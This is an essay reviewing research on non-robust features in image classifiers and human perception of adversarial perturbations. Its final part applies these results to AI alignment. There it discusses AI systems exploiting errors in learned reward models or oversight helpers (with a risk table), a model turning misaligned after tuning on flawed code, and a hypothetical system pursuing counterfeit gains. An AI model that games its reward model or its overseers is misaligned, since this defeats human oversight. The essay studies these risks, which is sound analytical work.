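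### Features calculated from a dataset and a kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, calculated non-robust features from a dataset and a kernel, or measure of similarity. In the neural tangent kernel, two images are similar if the same small adjustment to a network's weights would change its output on both. For most networks this measure changes during training. For an infinitely wide network trained in tiny steps, it stays fixed, and the fully trained network's average output for a new image x is

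f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y.

Here K is a table of the similarities between all pairs of training images, k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training image, and y lists the labels.

Tsilivis and Kempe then split f into separate features. A standard decomposition writes K in terms of directions vᵢ, each with a strength λᵢ (its eigenvectors and eigenvalues). The i-th feature is

fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) · (k(x)ᵀvᵢ) · (vᵢᵀy),

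and the features add up to f(x).

A case with two training images, labelled +1 and −1, suggests why some features are fragile. If each image has a similarity of 1 to itself and c to the other, the formula becomes

f(x) = (k₁ − k₂)/(1 − c),

where k₁ and k₂ are the similarities of x to the two images. When the images are quite different, with c = 0.1, the network multiplies the difference k₁ − k₂ by about 1.1. When they are nearly alike, with c = 0.9, it multiplies the difference by 10. To tell apart images that look alike to the kernel, the network has to amplify small differences, and an attacker can exploit that amplification. The divisor 1 − c is the strength λ of the only direction that distinguishes the two labels, so a small λ goes with a fragile feature.

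Tsilivis and Kempe found the same relation on MNIST and on the car and airplane images in CIFAR-10. They measured each feature's accuracy on held-out images, with and without a one-step attack. Features with large λ tended to be robust, and some were easy to interpret. For one car image, the fourth feature seemed to capture the dominant colour and the fifth the horizontal edges, fairly consistently across seven kernels. But many of the first 100 features predicted the label well and failed under attack, and these looked random to people.

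Perturbations calculated from the kernel alone also lowered the accuracy of wide, trained two-layer networks about as much as attacks on the networks themselves, and eventually brought it to zero. For networks of this kind, the architecture, images and labels determine the vulnerability before training begins.

Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel analysis is the strongest evidence that useful non-robust features do not depend on the chance details of one training run. The analysis still depends on the training method, because the kernel comes from an architecture and the formula describes a network fitted to labels. It also applies best to very wide networks trained slowly, whereas the kernel of a practical network changes during training. Keeping only the robust features did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust. Tsilivis and Kempe concluded that adversarial training is needed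 to create better robust features, and they observed that it changes a network's kernel more quickly than ordinary training does.

### Fragments of visible features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that fragile patterns might also be pieces of things that people recognise. The texture of a dog's nose, for example, may look meaningless in isolation and be easy to alter, yet predict "dog" because it belongs to a dog. They contrasted such fragments with artefacts, which predict the label but are unrelated to any visible feature.

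The test used networks trained on D_rand or D_det and images that kept only robust features. If fragile patterns were pure artefacts, the D_rand network should do no better than chance on these images, and the D_det network should do worse than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the D_rand network scored 21% to 23% and the D_det network scored 11% to 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the D_det network scored 22% to 24%, about twice chance.

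The D_rand result could come from leaked robust features, so the D_det result matters more, and on CIFAR-10 it is only slightly above chance. The ImageNet figure is higher but harder to interpret. If dogs dominate that dataset as they do in Restricted ImageNet, a network could beat uniform guessing by answering "dog" more than one time in nine. The experiment is evidence that fragile and visible features overlap somewhat, but it doesn't show that most fragile features are fragments of visible ones.

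The idea of fragments could help explain how a pattern can be in the data without every network using it. An image of a dog contains many fragments that predict "dog", and two networks could each learn a different selection. Springer and colleagues tested an ordinary network on images rebuilt from other networks' features. It correctly classified 58% of the images rebuilt from another ordinary network and 80% of those rebuilt from a slightly robust one. They inferred that networks share robust features more widely than fragile ones. However, images rebuilt from an ordinary network still look like the unrelated photographs they started from, which can mislead the network classifying them and may account for part of the gap.

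Adversarial examples made against a slightly robust network also transferred better. Targeted attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 rarely made other architectures predict the attacker's chosen label, but they succeeded far more often when the source network had a little adversarial training.

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs that whether fine detail helps also depends on the rest of the image. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained, or robust, one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 photographs, as one would expect if fragile detail helps. But only the robust network was right on another 2,140. Removing high frequencies from these 2,140 photographs corrected 31.8% of the ordinary network's answers.

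They then transplanted the high frequencies from those photographs into photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the same wrong label as before on only 0.17% of the resulting images, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Its original mistakes therefore did not come from a pattern that produces the same label regardless of the rest of the photograph.

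Zhang and colleagues present this as a challenge to the view that non-robust features help a classifier. But a feature that is useful on average can still mislead on some photographs. Their selection of photographs also exaggerates the recovery, because they chose images the network had misclassified, and accuracy on those can only rise. The transplant result is more informative, though the recipient images had enough other evidence for both networks to classify them correctly.

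### Training without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether networks that learn without labels can use the non-robust features of a supervised network. They tested three such methods:

- **Contrastive learning** trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs.
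- **Masked image modelling** hides patches of an image and trains a network to fill them in.
- **Diffusion** adds noise to images and trains a network to remove it.

They built two altered versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The non-robust version follows the recipe for D_NR, with changes of at most 0.5 in L2, and the robust version follows the one for D_R, with no limit on the changes. They trained networks on each version with each method, then kept each network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its outputs, using that version's labels.

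The table gives accuracy on unaltered test photographs as a share of what the same method achieves when it trains on the original images.

| | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust version | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust version | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust version | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust version | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

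The non-robust version of CIFAR-10 was as useful as the robust one for training with labels. It lost at least half of its usefulness when training without labels, and nearly all of it on Tiny-ImageNet. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one training method and are not "real" features.

They then reversed the experiment by extracting non-robust features from networks trained without labels. The next table gives accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs, where chance is 10%.

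| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 22% | 42% | 14% | 12% |
| Masked-image network | 14% | 9% | 33% | 22% |
| Diffusion network | 12% | 10% | 18% | 39% |

Each training method learned most from the features of networks trained the same way. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures, but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks, even when both were ResNets. If networks shared non-robust features only because they were trained on the same images, the training method should have mattered less.

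The boundary between contrastive and supervised methods is gradual. In one test, a contrastive network classified 78.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack and 70.3% when the attack used the full contrastive objective. Progressively removing the parts of that objective that have no counterpart in supervised learning lowered accuracy under attack to 33.2%. Accuracy fell below 1% when the attack targeted the classification loss itself.

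### Whether this refutes the 2019 claim

These results would refute the claim that any network trained on photographs will learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues made a different claim, that such features predict the label, and the supervised column of the first table supports it. A network can reach 91% of its normal relative accuracy on real photographs only if its training images contain something predictive.

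Li and colleagues reach their stronger conclusion by changing the definition of a useful feature. They count a feature as truly useful only if it works under every training method considered, and they score it by its worst result. Adding another method can lower a feature's score but never raise it. They justify this definition by analogy with backdoors, where someone plants a meaningless pattern in the training images of one class and the network learns to depend on it. An important flaw in the analogy is that a planted pattern does not occur in ordinary photographs and so cannot help to classify them, whereas the networks trained on non-robust features were tested on ordinary photographs.

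The low scores are also above chance. A score of 0.31 on CIFAR-10 would match chance only if masked image modelling were about 33% accurate on the original images, and 0.07 on Tiny-ImageNet would do so only if the contrastive baseline were about 7% accurate. Non-robust features are therefore probably still somewhat useful without labels, although much less so than robust ones.

A training method can miss a pattern that is present, and there is reason to expect this here. In the non-robust version, the useful pattern is a faint addition to a photograph of something else. A change of 0.5 in L2, spread over a CIFAR-10 image, adds only about 0.00008 to the mean squared error per pixel value, so a network trained to reconstruct images can ignore the pattern with almost no increase in error. Supervised training strongly favors learning the pattern, because nothing else in the image predicts the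 label. The robust version is an imperfect control for this problem, because its changes had no size limit and are plainly visible.

The second table also supports this conclusion. Contrastive, masked-image and diffusion networks each have their own fragile patterns that help classify real photographs, so such patterns are not specific to supervised learning. The experiment therefore supports a narrower version of the 2019 account, in which photographs contain many fragile patterns that predict labels and the training method largely determines which of them a network learns. Shared features can still explain why attacks transfer among supervised networks, but training on similar photographs is not enough to make networks learn the same features.

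Later work has mostly left this division untested. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. Networks trained on the mislabelled images reached a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 59% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, where chance is 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. So the effect extends beyond photographs of animals and vehicles. But all the networks were supervised and had the same design. Random labels also let robust features leak, so the figures may overstate what the non-robust features contribute.

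Their other finding fits Gilmer and Hendrycks's description of superficial correlations. On clean tissue images, an ordinary network scored 89% and an adversarially trained one scored 76%. After corruptions such as blur and contrast changes, the ordinary network fell to 25% and the robust one to 46%. The robust network also did better under corruption on three of the other four datasets. The fog result was the opposite, so whether avoiding fragile patterns helps depends on how the images change.

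*Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) reaches a conclusion closer to that of Li and colleagues. In models that learn from a single class and must recognise anything outside it, how useful a feature is also depends on the task the model is trained for.

### The robustified images under stronger attacks

Engstrom and colleagues had argued that the features belong to the data partly because ordinary training on the images in D_R gave a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues tested such networks with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and is harder to resist than PGD alone. With an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 15.7% under PGD to 3.7% under AutoAttack. Networks trained without labels on a robustified dataset did no better, scoring below 3% under an L-infinity attack of 4/255.

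The conference version of the paper concludes that the "robust" features are not robust under any of the training methods, including supervised learning. The preprint version describes the supervised network's robustness as limited and denies only that the features are robust across methods. This more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because Ilyas and colleagues had reported their best result, 48%, at a budget of 0.25, and the stronger attack was not run at that budget.

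Li and colleagues interpret the remaining gap between these networks and adversarially trained ones as a sign that some of the vulnerability lies in the model. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues offered a different explanation. They trained an ordinary network on a robustified CIFAR-10 and compared it with an adversarially trained network under L-infinity PGD attacks.

| Budget | Ordinary training, original images | Ordinary training, robustified images | Adversarial training |
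|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 42.2% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 61.6% |

If bugs caused the gap, most successful attacks on the middle network should have left other networks' outputs unchanged. Fewer than 10% did at 8/255. The rest changed features that separately trained copies of the network shared. The middle network had therefore apparently learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to have none. To check, Crawford and colleagues used that network as the filter for a second robustified dataset. The new images looked like the unrelated photographs they started from, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network.

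Crawford and colleagues' explanation is that robust features are partly built from fragile ones, as Springer and colleagues had argued. A rebuilt image of a frog still contains the textures of a frog, and an ordinary network can learn those textures and ignore the larger shape. Crawford and colleagues infer that a network's features depend on how it processes the images as well as on the dataset. Changing the images raised accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2% at the small budget, so the data clearly matter. But the adversarially trained network reached 83.2% from the original photographs, where every fragile pattern was still available.

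## Whether people can perceive the features, and whether using them is an error

Calling a perturbation "imperceptible" can imply that the added pattern has no effect on what people see, or that a classifier responding to the pattern is making a mistake, since people would ignore it. Experiments with human viewers can test the first claim, but the second depends on what counts as a correct answer for the classifier.

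Noticing a change is also different from being influenced by it. A person may see faint static on a photograph and dismiss it, or see nothing odd and still be slightly more likely to choose the attacker's label.

### Brief glimpses

Because attackers cannot compute a gradient through a human brain, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) relied on transfer in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a first layer to each that blurs the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 32 brightness levels out of 255 (an L-infinity limit). People could see the perturbation but, given enough time, generally still recognised the original object.

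The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random high-contrast patterns. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. At this speed people make errors even on clean images, so a small influence on their choices is easier to detect.

Participants made more errors on perturbed images, but any visual clutter might have that effect. Elsayed and colleagues used two controls to rule this out. In one, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The inverted perturbation had the same overall statistics but fooled the test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more errors with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, but marginal for spiders and snakes.

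In the other control, neither answer was correct. A participant might see an airplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. With a slightly larger budget of 40, people chose the attacker's class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The bias was significant only when they answered quickly.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reported what appear to be the same data, with an average increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. They suspected that the perturbation sometimes hides the parts of an image that distinguish the two classes. Even with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, people misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed images and 8.9% of the controls. The airplane test is less open to this objection,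 because hiding part of an airplane should not make it look more like a dog than a cat.

### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

For their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues reduced the perturbation budget to between 2 and 16 brightness levels and removed the time limit. In one, 389 participants saw two copies of the same photograph. For example, one copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and the photograph showed neither. Participants had to pick the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. The visible subject could not guide their choice, and always picking the sharper copy would not have worked for both questions.

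People chose the copy that the attack had pushed towards the class in question more often than chance, by an average of 5 to 7 percentage points. At the smallest perturbation budget, they chose it 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If every answer either followed the perturbation or was a random guess, people followed it on about 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

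The perturbations therefore affect people, but only slightly. This is some evidence for the features view, because there is no reason a quirk of one network's boundary would push people towards the class the attacker chose. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the agreement to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to.

However, attacking many networks at once favours patterns the networks share, so the 2018 results in particular may overstate the effect of an ordinary attack. Elsayed and colleagues informally observed that perturbations towards "dog" looked less dog-like when fewer networks were attacked. In a later comparison by Veerabadran and colleagues, perturbations from a convolutional model, the usual type for images, moved people's choices to 51.5%. Perturbations from a self-attention model, which can relate distant parts of an image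 directly, moved them to 52.5%.

When people compared the two kinds directly, they clearly preferred the self-attention perturbations, which contained more edges. People use edges to recognise objects, so part of the effect may come from faint versions of visible features rather than from textures that are meaningless to people.

Forced choices can also exaggerate how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often predict the labels machines gave to adversarial images, even images resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial cues, made easier by the short list of possible answers. With better controls, agreement fell nearly to chance.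 Most of those images looked obviously strange, so the criticism applies less to pairs of nearly identical photographs.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

People respond much more strongly when the perturbation comes from an adversarially trained network, as in the experiment that Davis cited. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people photographs for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and asked them to choose among nine animal classes. With an L2 budget of 30, these perturbations made people choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time (chance is 11%).

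Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had very little effect on people. Blending in part of a photograph of the target class, within the same size limit, did not work either. The effect therefore depended on the pattern of the robust network's perturbations as well as their size.

These perturbations are much larger than the ones in the 2019 debate. Spread evenly over the image, an L2 budget of 30 changes each pixel value by about 20 brightness levels, compared with about 2 for the budget of 3 that Ilyas and colleagues used on Restricted ImageNet. Even with the most effective robust network, the budget had to reach about 9 before people chose the target class 10% of the time. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second robust network.

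It is therefore only roughly true that people rely on robust features. At an L2 budget of 30, many of the features people use to recognise a dog are non-robust. Human vision tolerates much larger perturbations than an ordinary network does, but its tolerance has limits.

The small-budget results from Veerabadran and colleagues are also evidence against the word "only", though weaker evidence than they might seem. In Engstrom and colleagues' terms, the forced choices show that people are sensitive to these patterns, but not that they rely on them to recognise an unaltered cat.

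### What the brain detects and what people can learn

A pattern may also affect the visual system without changing what someone sees. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway the brain uses to recognise objects. On the first day of each experiment, they measured the responses of about ten recording sites to thousands of photographs. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained network to those responses and used PGD to design perturbations that should activate chosen sites without affecting the others. The next day, they showed the monkeys the perturbed images.

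One site produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second for a set of unaltered photographs, and an average of 514 with perturbations aimed at it. Over four experiments with more complicated targets, the intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations; a site's normal range spans about 4. The intended effect was about 2.6 times the size of the side effects.

The perturbations were nearly imperceptible to the researchers. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so the experiment did not measure whether the animals in the photographs looked different to them. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of activity in this region may correspond to much the same perception. If so, the brain may register some patterns in an image that do not affect what a person reports seeing.

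People may also learn to use signals they initially miss. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual attack by changing images to raise a robust network's score for the correct class. When people saw animal photographs for 17 milliseconds, these changes raised their accuracy from 75% to as much as 84%. Standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect.

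Talbot and colleagues then taught beginners to distinguish four species of moth or four kinds of skin lesion. The enhancements were strongest at the start of training and faded out before the end. The table shows accuracy on new, unmodified images, where chance is 25%.

| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, chosen at random | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading | 58% | 45% |
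| The same enhanced images in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Enhanced, with easier images first | 60% | 47% |

For one moth species, the enhancement enlarged a distinctive spot on each wing. The beginners may have learned to look for a visible cue they would otherwise have overlooked. The experiment shows that people can learn useful cues from a network, but this network was robust. People barely respond to an ordinary network's perturbations, so they might not be able to learn from them in the same way.

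### Style transfer and human-like features

If robust features are closer to human ones, similarity measured with adversarially trained networks should also be closer to human judgments. Reiichiro Nakano provided indirect evidence for this in the 2019 *Distill* discussion, using style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting. The method adjusts the photograph until its style and the painting's produce similar responses in a network's early layers, while a second term in the loss preserves the content. VGG, an older network, works well for this, but ordinary ResNets fail. Nakano found that an adversarially trained ResNet does better, although it was not trained for style transfer.

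VGG's predictions, however, are not much more robust than an ordinary ResNet's, so Engstrom and colleagues measured the robustness of individual layers. They calculated how far a small perturbation could move a layer's output and divided this by the typical distance between its outputs for two different images. By this measure, the first few layers of VGG and AlexNet, another older network, were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet.

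They then repeated style transfer using a single layer for the style. Robust layers worked, including the last layer of the robust ResNet, while the later, fragile layers of VGG and AlexNet failed. The choice of network for the content term made little difference.

People judge the result of style transfer by eye, so a layer that works well for it probably represents some of what people mean by style. But this was a visual comparison of a few networks, and early and late layers differ in more than robustness. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews other evidence, which is mixed. It cites findings that people more easily recognise artificial images that a network represents in the same way as natural ones when the network is robust, but also that robust networks still make different errors from people and may not use human-like features.

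### Discoveries or artefacts

Suppose an ordinary network uses a pattern that predicts "frog" but that people cannot use. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether such a pattern is a discovery about frogs or an artefact of how the network processes images.

The philosopher Buckner connects this question to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements predict different colours after t. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classification.

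W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped which similarities people notice, because noticing the useful ones helped their ancestors survive. This gives people some reason to trust a visible feature such as an animal's ears over a faint texture. But Quine considered the inborn sense of similarity only a starting point, and expected mature sciences to replace it with whatever categories worked best. Buckner points out that a network's features could be such categories.

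The ears and the texture resemble "green" and "grue" because both fit the training photographs, and they predict different labels only when an attack changes one and not the other. An important difference is that nobody can examine emeralds from after t in advance, whereas researchers can take new photographs with other cameras and in other places and check whether the texture still predicts the label.

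Buckner's main scientific example is protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes on a three-dimensional shape. Scientists had models based on principles they understood, but their accuracy seemed limited. The deep-learning system AlphaFold improved accuracy by about 15% the first time it entered a prediction competition. Buckner speculates that such systems may use "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread across the whole chain that people cannot understand. These fingerprints may be useful and hard to understand, like non-robust features, but that does not show that they are fragile in the same way.

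In his view, whether science should rely on such patterns depends on whether they are artefacts. An artefact is neither random noise nor a property of the thing under study. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps to predict where the sun is, but much of its appearance comes from the lens. Photographers know how flares arise and are not misled by them, but nobody has a comparable understanding of what neural networks produce.

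Buckner does not assume that a pattern is an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Those contrasts may be essential to explaining a mating display.

Buckner therefore calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning. Researchers would classify the useful but inscrutable features and find out which design choices produce each kind. They would also look for the same feature with very different methods, since a feature that keeps appearing is less likely to be a product of any one method. And they would test whether acting on the feature changes anything else. Buckner, for example, used to get a migraine aura whenever he cycled through a certain German forest in bright sunlight. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the migraine would not have changed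 the forest.

These tests are hard to apply to the evidence on images. Li and colleagues found differences between training methods, which would suggest artefacts, but methods can also differ because some miss a real pattern. Several methods can agree because they all pick up the same accident in how the photographs were collected. Human vision is a more independent check, and it agrees with the networks only weakly.

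An intervention can test whether a pattern belongs to the animal only if it changes the scene being photographed. Editing a dog's ears or erasing a faint texture in a photograph leaves the dog itself unchanged, so pixel edits cannot show which of the two features belongs to dogs. Researchers would have to photograph the same frog, for example, against different backgrounds and with different cameras. If the pattern stayed with the frog, they would have learned something about frogs, or at least about how frogs look in photographs. If it stayed with the pond or the camera, it would still predict the label in the original dataset, but for a reason unrelated to the animal.

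### Wrong by which standard

The MIT group argues that a network's use of such patterns is a fault only by a human standard. This seems right for ordinary test photographs, since a network that recognises a real frog by its faint texture has still given the correct answer.

The position is less convincing for the adversarial example itself. Elsayed and colleagues point out that an adversarial example has to cause a mistake, and that if a mistake simply meant disagreement with people, fooling people would be impossible by definition. Whether a number is prime, for example, does not depend on what anyone thinks. For photographs, they used the label that people had given to the unperturbed image and assumed that a small perturbation does not change the true class.

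Another way to judge a label is by which animal was in front of the camera. By this standard, "frog" is the wrong label for a perturbed photograph of a dog, even if no person ever looks at the photograph. People chose the standard, but the correct label does not depend on what they can see. Buckner objects that adversarial images are usually artificial, so there may be no fact about what they "really" depict. His objection is strongest for images that an optimiser built from noise, because no animal was ever photographed.

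The two standards conflict in the 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues. If the attack leads most people to label a photograph of a dog as a frog, a network that answers "frog" agrees with them but misidentifies the animal photographed, and the reverse is true of a network that answers "dog".

Human perception is even less useful as a standard for proteins. Replacing one amino acid barely changes the written sequence, but it may or may not change the protein's shape. If a model predicts a different shape after the replacement, laboratory measurements can show whether it is wrong, regardless of how similar the two sequences look to a person.

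## Whether the image results support conclusions about learned proxies in general

A network that recognises frogs by a faint texture still gets ordinary photographs right, so relying on the texture does no harm by itself. To turn the image results into a warning about AI systems in general, an alignment writer needs three premises:

1. Training leaves networks relying on predictive patterns that their makers did not intend.
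2. Something moves the inputs to places where those patterns no longer track the target.
3. The system acts on the resulting errors before anyone corrects them.

The 2019 experiments support only the first of these, and only for image classifiers trained on labels.

### What moves the inputs when nobody attacks

Random changes to an input rarely cause the errors that an attacker can. In an artificial dataset from Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker defeats a classifier that averages 10,000 weak coordinates by shifting them all slightly in the wrong direction. Random noise about 17 times as large as that shift mostly cancels in the average and leaves accuracy at about 98%.

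A change in circumstances can make a learned proxy fail, as Gilmer and Hendrycks's work on superficial correlations suggests. But developers can often measure that kind of failure by collecting new images.

Davis argues that a learned proxy can fail without an attacker or a new environment. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a learned function that judges whether an action looks good and is almost always right on natural inputs. Such a function "isn't safe if you use it to drive an enormous search", because the search may end at highly optimised inputs on which the function behaves very differently. The system doing the search doesn't have to be trying to fool anyone, because a search for high scores also finds actions that score highly by mistake.

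Some uses of a learned model involve no such search. Davis repeats the researcher Katja Grace's observation that image generators easily produce realistic faces, and he adds that they don't leave out the nostrils, whereas a programmer writing the rules by hand might. One commenter replied that such a generator only produces another sample like the ones it learned from, where nobody would expect adversarial inputs. Asking for a sample with an extremely rare, high score does amount to a search.

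### A grader that is right 9,999 times in 10,000

Suppose a grader correctly scores all but one in 10,000 of the plans a system would ordinarily propose. The exceptions are worthless plans that score higher than any sound plan. The system draws n plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score. It picks a worthless plan whenever the draw contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

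| Plans compared | Chance of a worthless choice if errors get top scores | Chance if errors score like ordinary plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.01% |

In the last column, the worthless plans' scores have the same spread as the sound ones', so the winner is no more likely to be worthless than any other plan, no matter how long the search runs.

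A proxy's accuracy on ordinary plans therefore does not determine whether a search is safe, because the result also depends on the scores of the plans it misjudges. Small errors can be harmless. Suppose each plan's score is the sum of its true value and an error, which are independent and normally distributed around zero with variances of 1 and 0.01. A plan with score s then has an expected true value of s/1.01, so higher-scoring plans are better on average.

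Image classifiers are closer to the dangerous case because attacks on them often produce a wrong answer with very high confidence. An attacker who follows the gradient also finds such an input in a few steps, whereas the system in the table can only find one by chance.

### Where AI systems contain such a search

Many proposals for training AI safely use a helper network to train or check a main network. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) expects the helpers to be exploitable and rates each main network's ability and incentive to exploit its helper.

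| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation of a person assisted by AI | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

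A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an output, and training pushes the main system towards outputs with high predictions. This is the search in Davis's argument, and it continues throughout training. A system that learns by imitation gains little from a helper's errors, because its training rewards it for matching examples. The table's ratings are subjective, as its caption states, but they show that the argument applies to some methods much more than others.

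One participant in an online discussion of reward models pointed out that developers deploy the trained system, not the reward model. Errors in the reward model then matter only if they lead the system to produce bad outputs, and people can keep adding judgements during training. This helps as long as people can recognise a bad output.

The board game Go provides evidence from outside image classification. Programs modelled on AlphaZero combine a network that suggests moves and evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* describes an attack that starts with positions from real games and finds others, equivalent in meaning, where these programs make mistakes that amateurs can identify. The attack worked on both the networks alone and the full programs, so looking ahead did not reliably correct the network's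 errors. But the researchers searched for these positions themselves, so the experiment does not show that a program's own search leads it towards them.

For language models, the argument is still mostly conjecture. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models tuned to write flawed code also declared themselves Nazis and behaved badly in other ways. Many kinds of good and bad behaviour may therefore be linked inside a model, which would make good behaviour easier to train. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this as a minor positive update. However, it expresses doubt that the model's internal "goodness" direction is "the real deal" that a superintelligence could safely steer by. Davis raised the same worry, which the coding experiment did not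 test.

### Turner's case that values need not be robust

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, agreed in 2022 that developers probably cannot build a grader without exploitable errors, but he denied that a safe system needs one.

He compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares only about doing things that she would evaluate as hard work, while the other cares about working hard. The first child looks for the plan she would rate highest, so her evaluation would have to be right about every plan the child could think of to keep that child working hard. The second child is not trying to get a high rating, so flaws in her judgement matter much less.

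In Turner's account, a value is a collection of influences on decisions. Someone who values candy might have thousands of these influences, such as a tendency to reach for candy when they see it, and would still value candy after losing a few. The influences direct the person's planning, but the person does not search for whatever would trigger them most strongly. A system that wants diamonds could also predict that fooling itself would produce few diamonds, and so reject a plan to do it.

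Turner accepts that such a system will sometimes overrate a plan. If he is grumpy while considering one of three research directions, he may pass over the best one, but he does not expect the mistake to be fatal. Similarly, with the grader above, a system that compares only three plans picks a worthless one 0.03% of the time.

One reply distinguishes two ways a system that wants a million dollars could go wrong. The system could tamper with its own mind so that it believes it has the money. Turner's argument covers this case, since the system's present values would rate that future poorly. The system could also print counterfeit money, because training left it with a concept of money that includes counterfeits. In that case, it is not deceiving itself and has no reason to reject the plan.

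Another critic made the same point about diamonds. The system's concept of "diamond" may differ from the developer's, and the system's concept determines which plans count as tricks. A plan that the developer regards as an exploit may therefore be, by the system's concept, a clever way to make diamonds. Turner's side answered that imperfect values do not imply disaster. A system with a decent person's present values might do about as well as one with the values that person would reach after ideal reflection.

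Turner sketches a planning program that starts with an empty plan, draws five possible changes, accepts one that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. PGD also builds adversarial examples from many small improvements, so taking small steps does not keep a search away from errors. The program would need another safeguard, such as a source of proposals that stays close to ordinary plans. Turner says the sketch leaves a lot out.

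His argument succeeds against the assumption that something will search every imperfect value for its worst errors, but it is weaker against the argument about proxies. If a system's concept of a frog includes a faint texture, the system will use the same concept when it reflects on its plans, so reflection will not reveal the mistake.

### Whether learners converge on human concepts

Mistaken concepts are less worrying if learning systems tend to find the same concepts as people. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that they do. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of learners will converge on the same abstractions. An abstraction is a short summary of something that keeps the information relevant to predicting the rest of the world. For example, an astronomer calculating a planet's orbit can treat its star as a single point with a mass.

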